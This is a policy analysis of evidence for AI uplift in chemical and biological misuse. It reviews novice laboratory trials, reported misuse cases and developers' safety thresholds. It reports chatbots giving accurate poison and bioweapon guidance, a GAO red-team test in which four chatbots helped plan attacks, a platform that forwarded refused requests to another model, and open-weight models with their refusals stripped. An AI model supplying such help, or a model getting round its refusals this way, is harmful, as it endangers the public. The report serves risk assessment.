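Reflection's biological trial can't be compared with these results, because it tested Beam against a similar open-weight model instead of a search engine. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes no gain over that model in the scale, sophistication or accessibility of harmful activity, but both models could still help a novice far more than the web does.

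In the biology study, models working alone often did better than novices using them. DualChem may show something similar. People with chemistry degrees scored about 48% with AI, while the best models scored about 67% alone, but the people may not have used the best models or answered all the same questions. Some of a model's ability seems to be lost when a person has to choose what to ask and which answers to accept. An agent that made more of those decisions might recover part of the loss, so this pattern supports the concern about agents more directly than the studies' headline results do.

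That would apply only to work on a computer. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a hands-on trial, 5.2% of novices with AI completed the full laboratory workflow, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that was not significant.

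## Laboratory trials with novices

All the published trials in which novices did laboratory work with AI help seem to be in biology. The closest thing in chemistry is a teaching exercise at St. Bonaventure University, described in *Exploring generative AI application in general chemistry* (2025). Students used ChatGPT and a chemistry chatbot to do calculations for a standard experiment and answer questions about it. The exercise may show what students learn from AI, but not whether AI helps a beginner get an experiment to work.

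The biology trials are still relevant to chemistry because participants used real equipment and could make mistakes that they then had to recover from.

### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the largest of these trials from 26 June to 22 August 2025. It recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* explains that most were undergraduates and half studied a biological subject, so they probably knew more than the average member of the public. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to a group with AI and internet access and 76 to a group with internet access alone.

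This comparison isolates the effect of AI better than the one in the Amazon experiment. The AI group had full access to the web, and Active Site blocked AI tools for the other group, including AI-written answers in search engines. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being randomly assigned to a group. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

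Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Staff gave them goals but no methods, so they had to find a procedure, work out how to use the equipment, and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. All the materials were low-risk. Participants could try each task as often as they liked. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task:

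| Task | With AI | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest, and it was significant among people who attended nearly every session (80% against 63%, p = 0.025). But the researchers tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests, and a Bonferroni correction for even four tasks would have required p ≤ 0.0125.

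The results are not what either side of the dispute would expect. More than half of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, and the AI group seemed to gain most on that task. Yet it should have been hard for beginners to do and for AI to teach, because it depends on clean technique and on judging by eye whether the cells are healthy. The AI group did worse than the internet group only on the DNA task, which involved the most computer work.

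### What the null result can rule out

When planning the trial, the researchers assumed that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting contests) predicted 12% and 27%, respectively. Nearly everyone overestimated how many novices would succeed, with or without AI.

Such low completion rates make a real effect hard to detect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising completion from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the change. The result is much better evidence against a large effect, because the upper end of its 95% interval corresponds to about 17% of the AI group finishing, well below what either the researchers or the forecasters expected.

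Because so few people finished, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI would multiply a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 in 100 novices could finish a similar new task using the internet alone, the best guess is that about 28 could finish it with AI, but the true figure could plausibly be from 15 to 52.

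That range includes 20, so the data are compatible with AI making no difference. But most of the range lies above 20, and the statistical model's estimated probability of some benefit was 85.5%. The trial therefore doesn't show that AI fails to help or, despite the 1.42 estimate, that it does help. The researchers chose this analysis after the fact, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance.

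They also broke four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that more of the AI group had completed each step, with one exception. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a group that leads at the first step of a task will often lead at most of the later ones. Still, it suggests that AI helped people get started and get further, even though it didn't clearly help them finish.

Even a large uplift in a trial like this wouldn't increase risk by the same factor. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* judged that if a future repeat found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely.

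### Wrong advice and the reanalysis

In the DNA task, participants first chose pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and a method for joining them, then joined them in the laboratory. The original analysis suggested that the laboratory work was the main obstacle. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, 56 seemed to have requested the right ones, but only 12 completed the task.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis published in November by SecureBio and RAND, compared those requests with the participants' notebooks. Many people had requested several pieces, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, 27 people used the wrong pieces, and another four used the right pieces with the wrong method. Only 29 had an approach that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. This success rate of 41%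 is about twice the rate the original figures implied.

Rodriguez and colleagues present 41% as an upper estimate, because the people who chose wrongly might have failed at the bench anyway. But it shows how much the desk stage could have mattered. If all 60 had used a workable approach and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 people, or 32% of the AI group, would have completed the task, compared with the 18% of the internet group who did.

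The models often gave incorrect advice in the AI conversations. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". The AI group submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but those requests were no more likely to be correct.

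Some people had taken the trial as confirmation that a lack of tacit knowledge stops novices from succeeding. The reanalysis weakens that interpretation, because developers can correct bad advice more easily than they can improve a user's manual skills. But 17 of the 29 people with a workable approach still failed, so the reanalysis doesn't refute it.

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the 2025 models' serious mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. They think a new trial could therefore find more uplift. This prediction is reasonable, and better supported than one based on higher general test scores, because it concerns mistakes that held back real novices.

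This is still a prediction about laboratory results, because the comparison covers only advice. People had made a similar prediction before the 2025 trial. According to METR (2026), one of the models available to participants, OpenAI's o3, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Yet the AI group completed the core tasks no more often than the internet group. A novice has to ask the right question, believe the right answer and carry it out. Even with better advice on the DNA task, novices would still have to complete the virus task, which fewer than one in five people in either group did.

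A repeat of the trial with newer models would test the prediction, but nobody seems to have published one. Luca Righetti, another senior author, proposes in the METR post that researchers run such trials about every six months. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and AI companies released four new frontier models while it was running. Even on Righetti's schedule, the results would usually apply to models that developers had already replaced.

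### Two small pilots

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five could use the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five could use only the internet. Each had two attempts at a three-day procedure for making bacteria produce a harmless protein.

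On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI finished, compared with one of the five without it. After two attempts, four people with AI and three without it had finished. A chemical analysis confirmed the protein in three samples from the AI group and two from the group without AI. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a first-attempt gap at least that large in AI's favour about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck, which makes both groups look more capable than they would have been alone.

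The pilot is more useful for what the researchers observed. In an earlier version, volunteers used a model that could see and speak, and it often told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model seemed to avoid this error, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down. A beginner at a machine needs to know which switch to press, and a long, accurate explanation of the theory may not help.

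Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes an even smaller pilot, with eight participants, which found no sign of uplift from Claude. Everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. The tasks were basic, so AI had little room to improve the results. Anthropic took the strong performance as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of a barrier than many people think. That is fair for basic tasks, but the low completion rates in the Active Site trial show that it doesn't hold for harder ones.

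### The UK institute's novice studies

AISI reports a much larger benefit, but it tested written instructions for a virology procedure. Non-experts who used advanced models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible set, compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so multiplying the odds by 4.7 does not multiply the success rate by 4.7. If 20% of the internet group had written feasible instructions, their odds would be 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of 1.175, or a success rate of 54%. If 50% of the internet group had succeeded, the rate would rise to 82%. AISI doesn't give the underlying rates, but the gain is large in either case.

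AISI's laboratory evidence is weaker. It found that novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, but gave no numbers or comparison group. It also found that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Determination may explain that link, since a determined person is likely both to ask more questions and to keep trying. In the Active Site trial, people who used AI more were not clearly more successful at growing cells.

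The 4.7 figure and the null result can both be right. If many of the people AI helps to write good instructions would still fail at a later step, AI can lead to far more good instructions but hardly any more finished work.

AI may also save time without changing who eventually succeeds. In the Los Alamos pilot, the AI group's lead shrank from two people to one when everyone had a second attempt. In the Active Site trial, people with AI grew cells successfully about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. Saving six days could keep an impatient person from giving up, though it may matter little to someone patient. Because Active Site paid participants by the hour, plus a bonus for completing the study, the trial doesn't measure how many unpaid people would have given up.

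### What carries over to chemistry

The findings about how people use advice are the most likely to apply to chemistry. In both biology and chemistry, a beginner has to notice that something is wrong, find the cause and try again. Active Site's participants had help noticing problems because they could send their DNA samples for analysis and get results within 24 hours. A beginner in a chemistry laboratory would need an equally reliable test of what is in the flask.

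The finding about confidence probably also applies to chemistry, because it depends more on people than on cells. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. People who haven't relied on AI for a long practical job may therefore overrate it. Growing doubt about AI could protect an honest student from bad advice, but it could also lead someone to ignore good advice.

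Sharing photographs with an AI model could help novices in chemistry or biology, since AISI says that current models can interpret images of both glassware and bacteria. But 40% of Active Site's AI group never uploaded an image, and those who uploaded more were no more successful at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A chemistry trial would need to let its comparison group watch videos, because excluding videos could make AI look more useful than it is.

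### What doesn't carry over

Active Site could allow unlimited attempts because a beginner who ruins a dish of cells can usually start again, but a mistake in chemistry may injure the person who makes it.

Safety may also help to explain the lack of chemistry trials. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that a task for novices must stay safe under any mistake they are likely to make, which rules out tasks whose harmless ingredients become hazardous when combined. Active Site let untrained people choose what to use from a stocked laboratory. Doing the same in a chemistry laboratory would be reckless, but a safer trial with only a few harmless materials would remove some of the choices that make the work difficult.

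Another difference is that Active Site supplied everything, so participants did not have to buy materials or set up a laboratory. Its results therefore do not show how much the need for regulated chemicals and specialised equipment, which Alampara and colleagues list as limits on misuse, would hinder novices.

The skills also differ, which could make uplift in chemistry larger or smaller. If Danzig is right that trained people can mostly follow a recipe in chemistry, written advice should be more useful there than in biology. But this should be true of advice from websites too, so the internet group would improve as well. AI would add a lot only if the public recipes were hard to find, incomplete or contradictory, and the AI system could fix that. The biology trials also worked with small samples, so they can't show whether AI would help a novice make a process work at a larger scale.

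For these reasons, neither the null result nor the estimate of 1.42 should be applied to chemistry. Active Site names chemical synthesis as a possible extension of its method. In a first trial, novices could try to make and purify a harmless dye from a short list of safe materials, following a procedure with one planted fault. The researchers could then measure the dye's purity and count how many people in each group found the fault.

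### Assistants and agents

In all these trials, the AI system worked as an assistant, so the participants' choices may have kept some of its ability from affecting the results, as in the written studies. An agent could have checked the choice of DNA with specialist software, asked for a photograph every morning and kept track of what had already failed.

AI systems have begun to take a larger role in professional laboratories. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* mentions early cases in which AI directs experimental design and people do the physical work. In a chemistry project that OpenAI describes, a specialised laboratory run by the company Molecule.one carried out 10,080 reactions. Such projects, like ChemCrow and Coscientist, show little about what a beginner could do.

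An agent could also hinder a novice. Someone who makes fewer decisions has fewer chances to notice that the plan is wrong, and may spend weeks carefully carrying it out. A trial with a third group, in which an agent ran the project and told each novice what to do next, would show whether the agent's help outweighed this risk.

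## Reported misuse of deployed systems

Reports of real misuse are worth studying because they involve people who may intend harm, unlike the volunteers in laboratory trials. But these reports have no comparison group and often contain little detail.

A report of this kind can establish up to four things:

1. A person asked an AI system about something harmful.
2. The system gave a useful answer.
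3. The person acted on the answer.
4. The answer made a difference, because without it the person would have failed, given up sooner or taken longer.

An AI system provides uplift only if someone can do more with it than they could have done without it. Someone who bakes bread from a chatbot's good recipe, for example, may have gained nothing if they already own a shelf of cookbooks.

### The Wall Street Journal's account

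In July 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarised the article for Gizmodo. The Journal's sources included current and former employees of AI companies. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the queries concerned poisons, so much of this account may be about chemistry.

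It isn't clear how long the queries took to accumulate. Pearl dates them to the summer of 2025, but The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* dates them from that summer onward. "Hundreds" includes only the users who came to OpenAI's attention. Some may have been novelists or students, and others may have meant to harm themselves.

Some evidence suggests the system gave useful answers. Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and, according to the Journal's sources, judged some of them "deadly accurate". The Decoder adds that some users got step-by-step guides that employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. That comparison suggests at least some of the worrying answers were about biology, so the accurate answers and the poison queries may not overlap much. Instructions that are easy to understand can also be hard to carry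 out, as the Active Site trial found.

OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities. It told the Journal that it trains its models to refuse harmful requests, evaluates them before release, and can detect and disrupt attempts to get harmful biological information. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries* reports that OpenAI also said it contacts the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm. The article notes that US law doesn't generally require companies to report such queries. Users had sent similar requests about biological threats to Claude, Gemini and Grok.

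If OpenAI followed its own rule, it didn't consider any of these users an imminent threat. It may have been right, but it can't see what people do after it bans them. The account therefore shows that people asked and ChatGPT sometimes answered, but not that anyone acted. The Decoder leaves open whether chatbots create new risks or just make existing information easier to find.

### Anthropic's misuse report

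Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes cases that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It groups them into seven areas, none of which is chemical weapons. It includes five biological cases and six involving conventional weapons.

Two of the biological cases are close to chemistry because they involve toxins. In one, a researcher used Claude to build an atlas of venom molecules and a system for optimising them, with the stated aim of finding painkillers and other drugs. In the other, a researcher redesigned several toxins on a computer for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. Anthropic's biological safety filter let most of this work through. The company says it designed the filter to keep novices from getting known weapons that could be catastrophic, whereas these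 users were studying new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons.

These cases provide little evidence about non-experts, because Anthropic describes the people in its biological cases as working scientists. It also does not claim that they intended harm. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026), an Associated Press story, was less careful and described the company as having blocked efforts by "bad actors". In the two toxin cases, Anthropic banned the accounts for using Claude from regions it doesn't serve, after much of the work was done.

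The conventional weapons cases include a clearer example of people acting on AI help. A group in Yemen used several instances of Claude in place of human software engineers to write guidance software for a rocket. The group test-fired a rocket, the test apparently failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why. Klempner worries about this sort of help after a failure. But Anthropic found no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon, and it says the people in these cases already had expertise in the hardware and access to it. In Bajema and Zarka's terms, Claude may have raised the ceiling for a skilled group. Writing software is also what AI agents do best, so the case is weak evidence about bench chemistry.

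Anthropic estimates uplift in some cases. For example, it judged that a researcher working on bird flu got mostly clerical help from Claude, partly because Anthropic's filters had limited the researcher to weaker models. Analysts make these estimates by reading conversations. Their judgements may be good, but they had no similar researcher working without Claude for comparison.

The absence of a chemical section doesn't show that chemical misuse is rare. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases and says they aren't typical. A company that puts more effort into detecting biological misuse will also tend to find more of it, even if chemical misuse is just as common.

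### Criminal cases

Police can sometimes recover a suspect's chats and link what the suspect asked to what they did. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, cites investigation logs showing that the man responsible for the January 2025 Cybertruck explosion in Las Vegas had used ChatGPT. Investigators also said that a suspect in the 2025 Palm Springs explosion had consulted a chatbot. Both cases involved explosives, so neither is an example of AI helping someone use a toxic chemical as a weapon.

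ASIS International lists other attacks that did not involve chemistry, including a stabbing at a Finnish school in May 2025 by a 16-year-old who had spent months using a chatbot to refine his plan. It writes that attackers have already used chatbots to "facilitate" mass-casualty events. A chat log cannot prove this, because it shows what a person asked and how the chatbot answered, but not whether the answers helped.

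One reported case is closer to chemical weapons. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper mentions an attack in India in which, he says, people consulted models about making toxic compounds. He concludes that "some amount of capability is there". That may be true, but the consultations alone don't show it. Casper doesn't say whether the models gave useful answers or whether anyone made anything, and he adds that there have been no major biological or chemical incidents so far.

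Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* draws on interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria. They described using chatbots since 2023 for conventional fighting, including to study failed attacks. A former commander said that "trial and error can kill you," whereas AI "gives you accuracy."

This is the most direct testimony that AI made a difference, but the former members could easily be wrong about what would have happened without it. In one successful attack, fighters reportedly used a chatbot's advice about modifying their motorcycles for jumps, along with a lot of practice. Pearl comments that a reputable book on off-road riding would probably have helped them too.

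| Case | Did the system give useful help? | Did anyone act? | Did it make a difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT users in the Journal's account | Sometimes, according to reviewers | Not known | Not known |
| Two toxin researchers | Yes, with research on a computer | No known attempt to cause harm | Not known |
| Rocket group in Yemen | Yes, though filters blocked many requests | Yes, in a test that apparently failed | It probably saved labour |
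| Las Vegas explosion | The logs suggest it gave some | Yes | Not known |
| Boko Haram | Yes, according to former members | Yes | Former members say so |

### Why these cases rarely show uplift

The last column is mostly empty because nobody observes what the same person would have done without AI. If the chatbot had refused, the Las Vegas attacker might have given up, made a mistake or typed the same question into a search engine. The Norwegian bomber taught himself before capable chatbots existed, so a successful attack with a chatbot does not show that the chatbot was necessary.

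A growing number of reported cases does not show that AI is helping plotters more. If half of all adults used a chatbot and plotters were no different, investigators would find a chatbot in about half of all plots, even if none of the plotters got anything useful from it. That share will rise as chatbots spread, just as the share of suspects with a map on their phone once did.

Even in a planned test, it can be hard to tell how much a chatbot contributed. In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, asked four chatbots for help with hypothetical attacks using explosives or targeting the electricity grid. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the investigators got usable information from each chatbot in under 12 hours and judged the plans largely viable. However,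 they had also used outside sources and their own experience, and OpenAI asked the GAO to clarify where the details in the plans came from.

Anthropic questioned whether the GAO's exercise showed any advantage over an ordinary web search. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026), the GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said measuring any speed advantage was outside its scope. Detectives trying to determine what AI added from a seized phone will usually know much less than the GAO's investigators, who had the full transcripts and could explain their own reasoning.

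A case would be fairly good evidence of uplift if records showed months of searches and failed attempts at a problem, followed by a solution a day after the person described it to a chatbot. Practice or luck might still explain the change, but investigators could put the searches, chats and attempts in chronological order. None of the reports described here includes such a timeline.

Specialists who have looked at the wider record also find little sign of a large effect. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, accepts that AI can make some terrorist activities more efficient but finds limited evidence that it significantly improves terrorists' operational capability. It argues that terrorists have historically preferred cheap, reliable and adaptable technology. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future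 of Terrorism* expects the effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to treat conventional threats as about as important as CBRN ones, which is reasonable given that most of the reported attacks were conventional.

### What the record misses

The record is also biased in the opposite direction, because much misuse probably goes unseen. Companies can report only what they notice, and they notice careless people more easily. Anthropic writes that people who openly state bad intent are often not very sophisticated, since more capable people can disguise their requests as ordinary research. It also found a platform that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic could see that this arrangement existed, but it wouldn't normally see the other model's answers.

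Using an open-weight model can leave no company record. Users have also removed the refusals from many of these models, and Casper told the Harvard Gazette that about 15,000 models altered this way are available. Anyone who used one for a chemical plot and then gave up would probably never appear in a report. If the plot went ahead, the only evidence of AI use might be on a computer that the police never found.

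Reports of misuse are biased in two ways. One bias exaggerates what AI contributed to the known cases, and the other keeps some cases from becoming known at all. These biases don't cancel out, and nobody has measured the size of either.

The lack of a major chemical attack is more informative than the lack of chemical cases in company reports, because a mass poisoning would be hard to miss even if AI's role in it stayed hidden. It still isn't very reassuring, because such attacks have always been rare. At the historical rate in POICN, there would be about a 48% chance of no such attack in two years, and at double that rate, about a 23% chance.

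### The Belfer Center's predictions

In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026) make nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack involving AI may occur.

Casper told the Harvard Gazette that he expects the first "major" event to involve either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. An event counts as major if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over a billion dollars of damage. He reasons that a developer that controls all access to a model can combine refusal training, filters and account monitoring, while open-weight models are much harder to protect.

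An attack aided by a closed model with strong safeguards would count against this prediction. But after an attack, people will be tempted to call the safeguards poor because they failed. The prediction would be easier to test if somebody independent rated the main models' safeguards now. Missing records could also skew the result. Investigators may learn of a closed model's part in an attack from the company's logs, but no company would hold logs for an open-weight model running on the attacker's own computer. The first AI-enabled attack that investigators recognise may therefore not be the first to occur.

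Casper says that something will happen eventually and that trends suggest credible risks "within months, or a year or two, if not now". Years without an attack wouldn't refute either statement, since "eventually" has no deadline and a credible risk may not lead to an attack. He is more specific about cyberattacks. Open-weight models have been about six months behind closed ones, so he thinks one might match the hacking abilities of this year's leading closed models by around Christmas.

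He is less certain about biological and chemical terrorism, partly because there is less open research. A cyberattack that cost two billion dollars would meet the definition of a major event but provide no evidence about chemistry. An event would be relevant to the dispute over public chemistry information only if it involved a toxic chemical and people with little training, and if records showed what they had tried before they asked an AI system.

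## How to weigh marginal uplift in chemical misuse

A knowledge test, a planning experiment and a history of past plots each measure a different part of the risk. Comparing these parts, or deciding whether a safeguard's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, requires combining them. A simple calculation can do this and show which numbers matter most, although nobody has reliable numbers to put into it yet.

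### Expected harm

Expected harm is the harm to expect on average, counting each possible outcome in proportion to its chance. A one-in-ten chance of losing £100, for example, is an expected loss of £10. For chemical misuse, an analyst divides people into groups, such as experts and non-experts, and adds the groups together:

expected harm = sum over groups of (group size × attempt rate × chance of success × harm if successful)

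The added risk from AI is this sum with AI minus the same sum without it.

This example uses invented numbers. A region has 10,000 experts and 10 million non-experts, and each year one person in a million in each group attempts a chemical attack. Experts succeed 20% of the time and non-experts 0.1% of the time. Every success does the same harm, so we can measure harm by counting successes.

| Group | Expected attempts a year | Chance of success | Expected successes a year |
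|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 experts | 0.01 | 20% | 0.002 |
| 10 million non-experts | 10 | 0.1% | 0.01 |

Experts and non-experts together are expected to succeed 0.012 times a year, or about once every 83 years. Non-experts succeed only once in 1,000 attempts, but there are so many of them that they account for five-sixths of the expected successes. If AI doubles non-experts' chance of success, it adds 0.01 expected successes a year, compared with 0.002 if it doubles experts' chance.

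So far the example supports people who worry about non-experts using agents. But suppose that non-experts succeed only 0.001% of the time without AI. A tenfold rise would then add 0.0009 expected successes a year, less than half of what doubling the experts' chance would add. People who believe that the need for materials and practical skill stops nearly all beginners have something like this case in mind.

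In this example, the two groups contribute equally when non-experts succeed 0.02% of the time, or once in 5,000 attempts. The dispute depends on numbers that nobody has measured well, because no trial could easily show whether real beginners succeed more or less often than that. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, researchers would need about 23,500 people in each arm of a trial, and the Active Site trial had 153 in total. Researchers can measure success at single stages, where it is more common, but they must then assume how the stages combine.

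### What two groups and one success rate leave out

AI might also change how many people try. In the first version of the example, doubling the non-experts' attempt rate adds 0.01 expected successes, the same as doubling their chance of success. Doubling both adds 0.03. Uplift studies can't measure changes in the attempt rate, because the researchers recruit the participants and tell them what to attempt.

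The attempt rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. POICN's 387 chemical plots over roughly three decades come to about two a year for every billion people, hundreds of times fewer than in the example, but POICN includes only plots serious enough to reach the public record. If an attempt includes anyone who spends an evening on the idea and gives up, attempts are much more common and a much smaller share of them succeed. Either definition works, as long as it is the same for the attempt rate and the success rate. Multiplying the number of people who ask a chatbot about poisons by the success rate of recorded plots would greatly exaggerate the risk.

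People between the two groups may matter most. Suppose the region also has 500,000 people with some chemistry training, who attempt attacks at the same rate and succeed 2% of the time. They would add 0.01 expected successes a year, as many as all 10 million non-experts. This is a reason to study this group, as Amazon and Nemesys did, but results for it can't replace results for the others.

Successful attempts at misuse also differ in how much harm they do. Suppose non-experts as a group succeed five times as often as experts, but each expert's success does ten times as much harm. Doubling the experts' chance of success would then add twice as much expected harm as doubling the non-experts' chance. Counting only the newly capable people leaves out this difference in harm.

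### Choosing the baseline

Calculating the sum "without AI" requires deciding whether the comparison world has no AI at all, every AI system except the one under test, or only the systems that existed on some earlier date.

The framework in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* has six steps:

1. identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources;
2. describe the risk that already exists;
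3. describe the defences that already exist;
4. look for evidence of marginal risk;
5. consider how easily new defences could deal with it;
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

The paper applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. The biosecurity study left out the existing risk and gave no evidence of marginal risk. Because of such gaps, none of the six could show by itself that open models had added to the risk, though their conclusions could still be right.

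The framework allows more than one baseline, and developers have chosen different ones. Amazon's consists of a search engine, published literature and online forums. Meta's includes "existing AI" as well as textbooks and the internet, according to a comparison of safety frameworks by Gupta and colleagues. Reflection compares Beam with other open-weight models.

Comparing Beam with earlier open-weight models suits Reflection's decision about whether to release it. Developers can't recall a model's parameters after releasing them, so people who want an open-weight model will have the earlier ones whether or not Reflection releases Beam. If Beam is no more helpful than those models, withholding it would prevent little harm. Beam scored near the bottom of the field on WMDP-Chem.

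But *Beam Model Technical Report* also describes Beam's chemical knowledge as "at the level of general, publicly available science". That claim is a comparison with libraries and the web, so a ranking of Beam against other AI models can't support it.

A comparison between two models can sometimes show the maximum uplift over other baselines. In Reflection's biological trial, 20 people without a scientific education had five hours to write a laboratory plan, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. The Beam group averaged 0.4 points. Since nobody can score below zero, the Beam group can't have beaten any comparison group, even one with no tools, by more than 0.4 points on average.

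That is reassuring about the typical user, though ten people are too few to rule out an occasional success. One Kimi user scored 56 points, about 85% of that group's total. When most attempts fail, the rare person who gets far accounts for most of the expected harm, and small trials are likely to miss such people.

### How small steps accumulate

Suppose each new model raises a non-expert's chance of success by 5% over the best model before it. A developer that compares its model only with the previous one can fairly call the increase small, and if every developer treated increases below 10% as immaterial, none of these releases would count as material. After ten releases, however, the chance has risen by 63%, because 1.05 to the tenth power is about 1.63. In the first version of the invented example, the ten releases together add about 0.006 expected successes a year, though each adds less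 than 0.001.

Comparing a new model with a fixed baseline, such as the search engines and AI models of a chosen year, would show the total uplift since then. This is a poor guide to the effect of a single release, though, because it attributes to the newest model help that people could already get from older ones. Developers could also report a comparison with current models, which would show what the release changes.

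The 63% figure also depends on each model improving on the best one available. Ten models that are each 5% better than their predecessors but no better than the best available model add nothing for someone who could have used that model. Repeated trials against a fixed baseline could test whether small improvements accumulate in chemistry.

### Three developers' thresholds

Developers use thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. The comparison by Gupta and colleagues shows how much the wording differs:

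| | Amazon | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | Non-experts | "Novice actors" | People with an undergraduate-level background |
| What the model must do | Give expert-level, interactive instruction with material uplift | Provide expert knowledge and step-by-step help | Help significantly to create or obtain a weapon and deploy it |
| Must success be reliable? | Yes | No | No |

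Amazon's threshold is the hardest to cross because a model must meet every part of it. The most important part is that a non-expert must be able to "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon. In the invented example, a model that doubled non-experts' chance of success to 0.2% would raise total expected successes by more than 80%, but a method that fails 998 times in 1,000 isn't reliable. A threshold based on reliability can identify a model that turns a typical beginner into a capable attacker, but it isn't designed to detect a small improvement spread across a very large number of people.

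Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help with making known weapons, mainly for people with basic technical training, and CB-2 concerns novel ones. The dispute over public chemistry information is mostly about CB-1, because published information describes weapons that already exist. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the company's recent changes, so CB-2 decisions from before and after the change may not be comparable.

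OpenAI's threshold covers five stages from idea to release and, unlike Amazon's, does not require reliability. If *Mind the Chemical Gap* is right that OpenAI judges chemical and biological capability together, mainly by biological tests, a rating based on this threshold provides little information about chemical capability.

#### Measured and precautionary determinations

| Model | Chemical determination | Basis |
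|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Nova 2.0 Lite | Below the threshold | Measured, in an experiment with people |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | Treated as having CB-1 capabilities | Precautionary |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | Not CB-2 | Tests and expert judgement |
| Reflection's Beam | "Limited" | A knowledge test, compared with other open-weight models |

Amazon's determination has the most direct evidence, because an experiment with people found no material uplift in chemistry. Amazon writes in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* that the result confirms the effectiveness of its existing safety systems, but the model may have been unable to help much even without them. Testing the same model with and without its safeguards, as EBRC recommended, would show whether it was unable to help or able but refused.

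The number of participants also needs explaining. Amazon's report on Nova gives nearly 800, while Gupta and colleagues count 527 with usable plans. It seems likely that both describe the same exercise, because both found uplift only in the radiological part. If so, about a third of the participants didn't produce a usable plan. If people without AI were more likely to drop out, the comparison group would be left with its more capable or determined members, and AI would appear to help less than it did.

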